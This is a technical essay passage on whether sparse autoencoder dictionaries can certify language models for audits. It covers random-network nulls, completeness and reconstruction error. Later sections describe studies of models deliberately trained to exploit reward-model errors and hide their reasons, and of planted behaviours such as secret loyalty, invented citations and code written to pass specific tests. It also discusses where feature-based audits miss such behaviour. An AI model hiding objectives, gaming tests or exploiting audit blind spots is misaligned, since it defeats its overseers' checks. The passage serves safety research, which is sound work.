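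For each version, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 latents per SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the explanations. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The control scored close to chance, which shows that the test doesn't give every dictionary a good score. Training SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two models they checked. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

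A random network may score so well because some of its latents fire on a particular word regardless of its meaning. One latent in the step 0 version fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. A latent in a network with random embeddings fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". An explanation of such a latent only needs to name the word to do well on a fuzzing test.

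#### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues measured how strongly each latent depends on particular tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of the latent's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy therefore distinguished the trained models from the randomised ones when the explanation scores did not.

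High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents fired on unrelated tokens. High entropy combined with a high explanation score is more informative. Some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both, firing on many different tokens that fitted one description. In the randomised versions, latents that fired on more kinds of token generally had worse explanations. Heap and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept, and it would miss some learned features. For example, a latent that fires on "trainers" only when the word means shoes has an entropy of zero, although telling the two meanings apart requires context.

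### Whether a random network is a fair null

A defender of SAEs can reply that the latents in a random network may be correct. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of features, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $\mathbf{z}$ lists their strengths. After a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the activation is

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\,\text{noise}.$$

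The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so the same features are present at the same times. An SAE that finds the columns of $WD$ describes this layer accurately. Heap and colleagues make this point and suggest that random networks may largely preserve sparse structure in their input.

Random networks may also create some apparent sparseness of their own. Heap and colleagues gave a small, random two-layer network either artificial sparse data or Gaussian data with no sparse structure, then trained SAEs on its outputs. The sparse inputs had been much easier to describe with few active latents than the Gaussian ones, but the outputs differed only slightly in this respect. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

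The reply is right if the claim is only that a latent tracks something present in the activations. A random transformer isn't a null model for that claim, because the identity of the token really is present. But the reply doesn't address the stronger claim that the latent shows something the model *learned*. For that claim, the random transformer is a fair null, and high explanation scores give little support. An auditor usually needs the stronger claim, since finding out whether the word "trainers" appears in a text doesn't require an SAE.

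#### Evidence that trained models do score higher

Other comparisons have been more favorable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues' explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer models, which is consistent with the larger gap in small Pythia models. On chess, random networks also did much worse than trained ones on most board properties. Heap and colleagues argue that chess is a poor guide to language because many concepts in language are rare, while useful chess concepts such as forks need not be.

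Karvonen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in SAEBench, using the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher than SAEs on the randomly initialised one, except on TPP. This seems to conflict with Heap and colleagues' results for a model of the same size, but the two teams ran different tests. SAEBench used the model at initialisation. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, this version resembled the trained model less than the versions with noise matched to the trained weights did, so it is an easier null to beat. SAEBench also includes many tests besides explanations.

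Some of those tests can give the two models different scores for reasons that have little to do with the dictionary. Information about professions or sentiment is probably harder to extract from a random network than from a trained one, so sparse probing should score lower on the random network even if both SAEs are equally good. TPP has a similar problem because it measures drops in the accuracy of probes that start out much less accurate on the random network. Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

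### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping the trained language model and limiting what the dictionary could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions and learns its other parameters. A frozen-encoder SAE keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen SAE can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

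Their headline result, that restricted dictionaries match fully trained ones, combines scores from different versions. Neither the frozen decoder nor the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained SAE on both sparse probing and RAVEL. The reported scores are 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAE on explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which scored only about 0.55 on RAVEL in the same comparison, and the 0.73 is from the soft-frozen SAE, which scored 0.66 on probing.

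"Match" also overstates how close the wider results were. Across three layers in two language models, Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each of three measures. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 tests for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for RAVEL. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in each set of 30. These tests used only three training runs per SAE. The explanation scores came from a single run, so the 0.03 gap on explanations is hard to interpret.

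#### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

A minimum cosine of 0.8 sounds strict, but it leaves a lot of room. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{f}$ any feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{f},$$

which also has length 1. Its cosine with the starting direction is 0.8, so it obeys the rule, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, so almost any latent can start from a nearly perpendicular direction and reach about 0.6. Without learning, even the nearest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

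Several latents together can approximate $\mathbf{f}$ better than one can. If four latents with perpendicular starting directions all move towards $\mathbf{f}$ in this way and fire equally, their random parts partly average out, and the cosine between their sum and $\mathbf{f}$ is 0.83. With ten latents, it is 0.92. The encoder has no such restriction, so each of these latents could also learn to fire at exactly the right times.

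Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is less than $10^{-315}$. A soft-frozen latent therefore almost certainly can't match such a feature exactly, but it may still have learned something about it, so the soft-frozen SAE is a weak null model.

They also tested stricter limits. The table combines these results with those for a completely frozen decoder. All the SAEs used the BatchTopK design on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with random starting directions spread evenly over all orientations:

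| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 lowered the RAVEL score by only 0.05. Freezing the decoder completely, which removed the remaining freedom to turn by about 18 degrees, lowered it by another 0.12. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, so the frozen decoder kept less than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing. Much of the soft-frozen SAE's success therefore seems to come from learning, even though the learned adjustments were small.

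Such small adjustments are enough, which is still worrying for anyone who interprets each direction on its own. With a limit of 0.95, about 90% of every direction's squared length lies along its random start, yet the RAVEL score is close to normal. The way RAVEL chooses latents may help explain this. In the SAEBench version, which Korznikov and colleagues used, a procedure trained on 7,000 examples selects the latents that best change one fact while preserving the others, so it can assemble a useful group from latents that would be poor features individually.

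RAVEL was also less informative in the other settings. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and a layer of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.51 and 0.53. The frozen versions scored close to them, mainly because the trained SAEs barely did better than an edit that changes nothing.

#### Which part to randomise

Freezing the decoder is the wrong control for explanations and sparse probing, because the SAE can still learn which inputs activate each latent. This probably explains why probing accuracy in the table doesn't fall when the decoder is completely frozen.

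The frozen encoder is a fairer null for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. SAEBench reports 0.65 for individual dimensions of the residual stream, so random firing patterns were no better for probing than the units SAEs are supposed to replace.

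Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, but in a narrower form. A dictionary whose latents respond to random directions achieves almost two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a probing accuracy of 0.72 represents. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted SAEs alongside any new design, repeating the comparison from several random starts and examining the gap separately for each measure.

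The significance of a gap depends on how much scores vary between repeated runs. On explained variance, the trained and soft-frozen SAEs differ by 0.067, while repeated runs vary by only about 0.001, so the test separates them easily. On RAVEL they differ by 0.008, which is less than the 0.04 or 0.05 by which repeated runs vary. If the measure is precise enough, even a small gap can be good evidence that learning improved a score, but it doesn't show that the dictionary learned the network's own features.

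### Nulls that are wrong in more realistic ways

A random dictionary is an extreme example of a wrong one. The usual worry about an SAE trained on billions of tokens is that it has merged features that usually occur together, split one feature into many, or let one latent take over part of another's function. Dictionaries with these faults have still learned a great deal from the data, so they should pass more tests than random ones. The pass rate of random dictionaries therefore probably underestimates how often dictionaries with realistic faults pass.

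Vision researchers had a more useful comparison, because ICA, sparse coding and K-means are serious alternatives that all learn from photographs. For activation dictionaries, a similar null would be a trained SAE with a deliberate fault. A researcher could replace pairs of latents that often fire together with single merged latents, retrain the rest of the dictionary and repeat the tests. Suppose the original dictionary scored 0.90 on explanations, a random one 0.70 and the merged one 0.89. The gap of 0.20 between the original and the random dictionary would be good evidence that the original had learned something from the data, but with only 0.01 between the original and the merged one, the test would be almost useless for detecting merged features.

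## Certifying that no important feature is missing

A dictionary could pass all these tests and still lack the feature an auditor most needs. Explanation scores and interventions apply only to latents already in the dictionary. Sparse probing can reveal missing concepts, but only ones that people have labelled.

Suppose an auditor runs a language model on thousands of conversations and reports that no latent for deception fired. This is reassuring only if a deceptive model would have made such a latent fire. As an illustration, say the auditor starts out 10% confident that the model was planning to deceive someone. If it was, there is a 60% chance that the dictionary has a latent for this, and a 50% chance that such a latent would have fired at least once. An alarm would then have had a probability of 30%. If false alarms never happen, the probability of deception after a silent audit is

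$$\frac{0.1\times 0.7}{0.1\times 0.7+0.9}\approx 7.2\% .$$

Running more conversations might raise the 50% to nearly 100%, but the answer would still be about 4.3%, because more text can't add a latent to the dictionary. To get it below 0.1%, the auditor would need a dictionary that would have raised an alarm more than 99% of the time.

### Completeness for a stated question

Completeness, as mentioned at the start, is relative to a question. A dictionary without a latent for a particular village may be complete enough for finding out whether a model hides its mistakes from users. The question should name the behaviour, the model and the kind of text. For each relevant feature $f$, the auditor then needs a known set of latents $S_f$ such that

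$$P(\text{some latent in } S_f \text{ fires}\mid f \text{ is present})\ge 1-\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest miss rate the auditor will accept.

A dictionary can be incomplete in three ways. It may have no latent for a concept, it may have a latent that misses some of the concept's occurrences, or it may leave relevant content in the reconstruction error, where no latent describes it. These gaps overlap, because a concept without a latent often contributes to the error, but they need different tests.

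Whether a dictionary is missing a feature also depends on exactly which feature is meant. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that were related to deception and power-seeking. They warned against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A latent for the topic of deception should fire on a spy novel, but it might not fire when a model deceives someone about a spreadsheet.

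### Concepts without a latent

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a concept had a latent, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents. A language model described each latent, and a person judged whether any description matched the concept. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the less likely it was to have a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

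Training produces this pattern because a latent reduces the error only on text where its concept appears. As a rough illustration, suppose the $r$-th most common concept has frequency proportional to $1/r$, and a dictionary of $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common concepts. The rarest concept it learns then has frequency proportional to $1/N$, so learning a concept a hundred times rarer takes a dictionary a hundred times larger.

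Real dictionaries probably do worse than this. Bussmann and colleagues found in 2024 that some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent finer versions of concepts that a smaller one already had. Others never fire. In the largest of the three dictionaries, 65% of latents did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest, so a dictionary 32 times larger had only about 11 times as many active latents. Some of the inactive ones could still be good latents for very rare concepts, since a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of being absent from such a sample.

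The same thing happened with synthetic data, where most designs missed nearly all the rare planted features. This is worrying for an audit because examples of a language model deceiving its developers are probably rare in ordinary text, even though discussions of deception are common. An auditor can sometimes still learn something when a latent is missing. Text about a London borough without its own latent might still activate latents for London and for local government, which would narrow down the topic without identifying the borough.

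#### What a sample of concepts can show

An auditor could estimate how many concepts a dictionary is missing by testing a sample. Suppose the auditor draws 300 concepts at random from a list and finds a working latent for every one. If a share $p$ of the list had no latent, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% limit after $n$ tests without a failure is roughly $3/n$.

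The limit applies only to concepts drawn in the same way from the same list. If one in a thousand concepts on the list concerns hidden objectives, and the dictionary lacks all of these, there is a 74% chance that the sample includes none of them. If the list comes from an encyclopedia, the result doesn't cover variables that a network uses but nobody has named.

Even a valid limit of 1% may be too weak. If a question depends on 20 features and each has an independent 1% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing is 18%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require testing 30,000 concepts without a miss, and the London boroughs example suggests that dictionaries of this kind would miss a concept long before that.

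### Dictionaries from different random starts

Another way to look for missing features is to train a second dictionary and see whether it contains anything new. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M.

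Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and appeared to track something unrelated. An auditor with only that other dictionary would probably have had no latent for those names. The rarest latents were the least likely to recur, which is again a problem for an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

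#### A capture-recapture estimate

It is tempting to use the overlap to estimate how many features exist. Ecologists do something similar with animals. They catch and mark $n_1$ animals, release them, later catch $n_2$, and count the number $m$ that already have marks. Their estimate of the whole population is

$$N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

As an illustration, if we treat the two Llama dictionaries as capture-recapture samples of $n$ latents each, with $0.3n$ in both, the estimated total is $n^2/(0.3n)\approx 3.3n$, or about 437,000 features.

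This number is unreliable because the formula assumes that every feature is equally easy to catch and that the catches are independent. Paulo and Belrose's other results show that these assumptions can't both be right. They trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other eight, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, of latents would appear in just one dictionary. The actual share was about 35%. It fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

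If some features are much easier to learn than others, the formula underestimates the total. Suppose there are 1,000 common features that every dictionary finds and 9,000 rare ones that each dictionary has a 10% chance of finding. Two dictionaries would find about 1,900 features each and share about 1,090, so the formula would give about 3,300 instead of 10,000. Because Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, they may also tend to miss the same features.

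An estimate of missing features based on the overlap between dictionaries can be too high if the unshared latents are not separate features. Suppose a network represents colour, shape and size along perpendicular directions of equal length. One dictionary has a latent for "red" and another has one for "large red circle". Their cosine is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, so they don't count as shared, although both dictionaries may cover the same content. Low overlap alone therefore can't show whether features are missing or the dictionaries divide the same content differently.

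High overlap doesn't show completeness either. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty, and earlier studies had reported over 90% for smaller dictionaries on GPT-2. Principal component analysis can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions, but it usually returns the same ones on every run, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missing features.

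### Latents that miss occurrences

After finding a relevant latent, an auditor still needs to know how often it fails to fire. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure rigorously, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and removed any English in parentheses. The latent for the bridge was the most active one every time. This is a good result, but the bridge is an easy case because it is world-famous.

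A latent may also cover only part of a concept. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs in computer code, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They suspected that many other latents represented other kinds of coding error. An auditor who watched only this latent could miss the errors that activate the others, so the auditor needs to find the whole set $S_f$.

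These misses do less harm if they are random. If a latent has an independent 50% chance of firing each time a concept appears, it will miss ten appearances in a row only about once in a thousand. But the "living room" latent described earlier did not fire on the French phrase, and running it on more French conversations wouldn't help. An auditor therefore has to test a latent across languages, styles and contexts, as well as on a large amount of text.

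Researchers can partly fix the misses that occur when a rare latent barely makes the cutoff in an SAE that keeps only the most active latents. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by about 9 percentage points on new texts, while reconstruction changed little. Many misses remain, and the method can't help with a concept that has no latent.

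### Content left in the reconstruction error

Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents left up to 35% unexplained. If this remainder were only noise, an auditor could ignore it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it has structure by trying to predict it from the original activations.

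Missing features can make a dictionary's error predictable from the activation. Suppose an activation is $(z_1,z_2)$, where each entry is 1 if a feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the dictionary has a latent only for the first feature. The error is then $(0,z_2)$, which a linear map can predict perfectly by keeping the second entry and discarding the first. The squared length of the error is $z_2$, which is also a linear function of the activation. However, a layer that uses some directions on almost every input, rather than sparsely, could also make the error predictable.

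Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps to predict a dictionary's reconstruction error from the original activation, using public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. The maps predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length, so the error is not just noise.

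The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries got wider, as we would expect if the extra latents were learning missing features. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant across very different widths when the number of active latents (L0) was held fixed. Engels and colleagues hypothesise that this trend continues, in which case widening the dictionary will never remove that remaining error. Allowing more latents to be active reduced it, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this can make rare latents less reliable.

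This persistent part of the error seems to contain fewer unlearned features. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on it, the latents were less interpretable than those from an SAE trained on the predictable part. Both parts still increased the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so some content that affects the output may be hard to describe with any larger dictionary of this kind. A slower search for the best latent activities reduced the persistent part only slightly, which suggests that the SAE's one-pass encoder isn't the main cause.

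Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. This helps auditors, who can identify the passages that a dictionary describes poorly and examine them by other means. But a larger dictionary is therefore not an independent check on those passages.

Rare features barely affect the average reconstruction error, so an auditor has to check the error on each passage. The content lost in reconstruction can matter for safety. In a Google DeepMind test, probes for harmful intent did worse on reconstructions than on the original activations.

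### Audits of models with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on a model whose hidden objective the organisers knew. Developers often train language models using scores from a reward model, which imitates human ratings. The organisers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide its reasons. It also began exploiting the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 habits.

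Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model:

| Team | Access to training data | SAEs | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Over 14 | Over 70 | No |

On the first team, one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through almost 200 of the most active latents. One of these latents fired on text about errors in reward models, and its examples led the researcher to the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 pretraining texts.

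The SAE might have detected only that the sentence and the documents were both about AI behaviour, although it first seemed to have exposed knowledge that the model was hiding. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The search did not use the audited model, yet it ranked an invented document 20th.

Other comparisons were more favourable to the dictionary. Semantic search usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, but latents for reward-model errors were active on some such examples. These latents were also active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Only 83 of a million latents were active on more than 90% of these markers, so an auditor could easily read all their descriptions, and two of the 83 concerned reward-model errors.

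These results don't show that a dictionary would contain a latent for a real hidden objective. The SAEs had been trained on the invented documents, which stated the secret explicitly, while a real objective might come from many small influences that no document describes. The organisers were also surprised that SAEs trained only on the pretraining text had better latents for the reward-model errors than SAEs trained on a mixture with 3.4% of its data, mostly chat, from later training. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check which dictionary represents it better.

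#### A larger set of hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations, in Llama 3.3 70B. They used four training procedures for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run.

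The agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours through ordinary conversation alone. SAEs provided little benefit on any kind of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It used another language model to write many openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them, because latents about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Two other tools did better, with 15 of 16. In another case, the SAE supplied a relevant latent, about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent did not work out that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

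The SAE tool was not designed for completeness. It used a dictionary that the company Goodfire had released about a year earlier for the original Llama model, so the dictionary could not have learned latents specific to the planted behaviours. For each token, the tool listed only the 50 most active latents, and it discarded tokens whose latents did not share a clear theme. This filtering makes sense for finding leads, since the unfiltered output was too long and noisy for the agent. But it could remove a weak or isolated latent that an auditor would need to see before declaring a model safe.

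Neither study measured how often auditors wrongly clear a model, because every model had a problem and the auditors knew they were looking for one. A better test for certification would mix models that have planted behaviours with normal ones and let the auditors declare a model clean. It would also need many planted behaviours, because even if auditors found all 14 of 14, their miss rate for behaviours of that kind could be as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence level.

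### Enumerating features or looking for leads

Olah (2023) discusses claims such as "a model will never lie" in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note about long-term goals. Ordinary testing estimates how a model behaves on average over some set of inputs, but this claim covers every input, including ones unlike any that were tested. Olah suggests that researchers might be able to reason about all of a model's behaviour by enumerating a complete set of its features. He calls the idea "vague, highly speculative".

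Inspecting features is attractive because there are far fewer features than situations. A hundred features that can each be present or absent have about $10^{30}$ combinations, but only the hundred features need to be inspected. Olah also gives a reason not to rely on probes for known concepts. A layer of a vision network may have detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes but not yet for a dog's head. A probe trained to find dog heads will still succeed by combining those detectors, so it will seem to confirm a feature that isn't there. Starting from the network's own features would avoid this mistake and could reveal dangers that nobody thought to look for.

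The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption behind this plan, that a network's activity consists entirely of features that someone could list. It argues that weaker versions of the hypothesis are probably true and the strong versions are probably false. Paulo and Belrose similarly conclude from their overlap results that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

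However, enumeration may not need a unique list. Suppose "red" is the dangerous feature in the earlier example of colours and shapes. A dictionary of combinations has no latent for red, but an auditor could flag both "red circle" and "red square" and miss nothing. A more serious problem than disagreement between dictionaries is that researchers have no good way to show that any one dictionary covers everything relevant. The London boroughs example and the structured error both suggest that current dictionaries don't.

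Inspecting features one at a time could also miss dangerous combinations. A latent for chemistry and one for evading detection might each be harmless in most contexts but dangerous together. The roughly 12 million active latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary form about 70 trillion pairs, far too many for people to inspect. Olah hopes that features fall into organised families, which would reduce the work. He also considers having AI systems do the inspection, but notes that we would then have to ask whether we should trust them.

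Researchers who use dictionaries only for leads avoid most of these problems. They can check a suspicious latent against the training data, question the model about it or intervene on it, and they lose little if the lead is wrong. The evidence for this use is better so far, although in both audit studies methods that needed fewer resources often did as well. However, an auditor who finds no leads has learned very little unless someone has measured how often the same search finds comparable problems known to be present.
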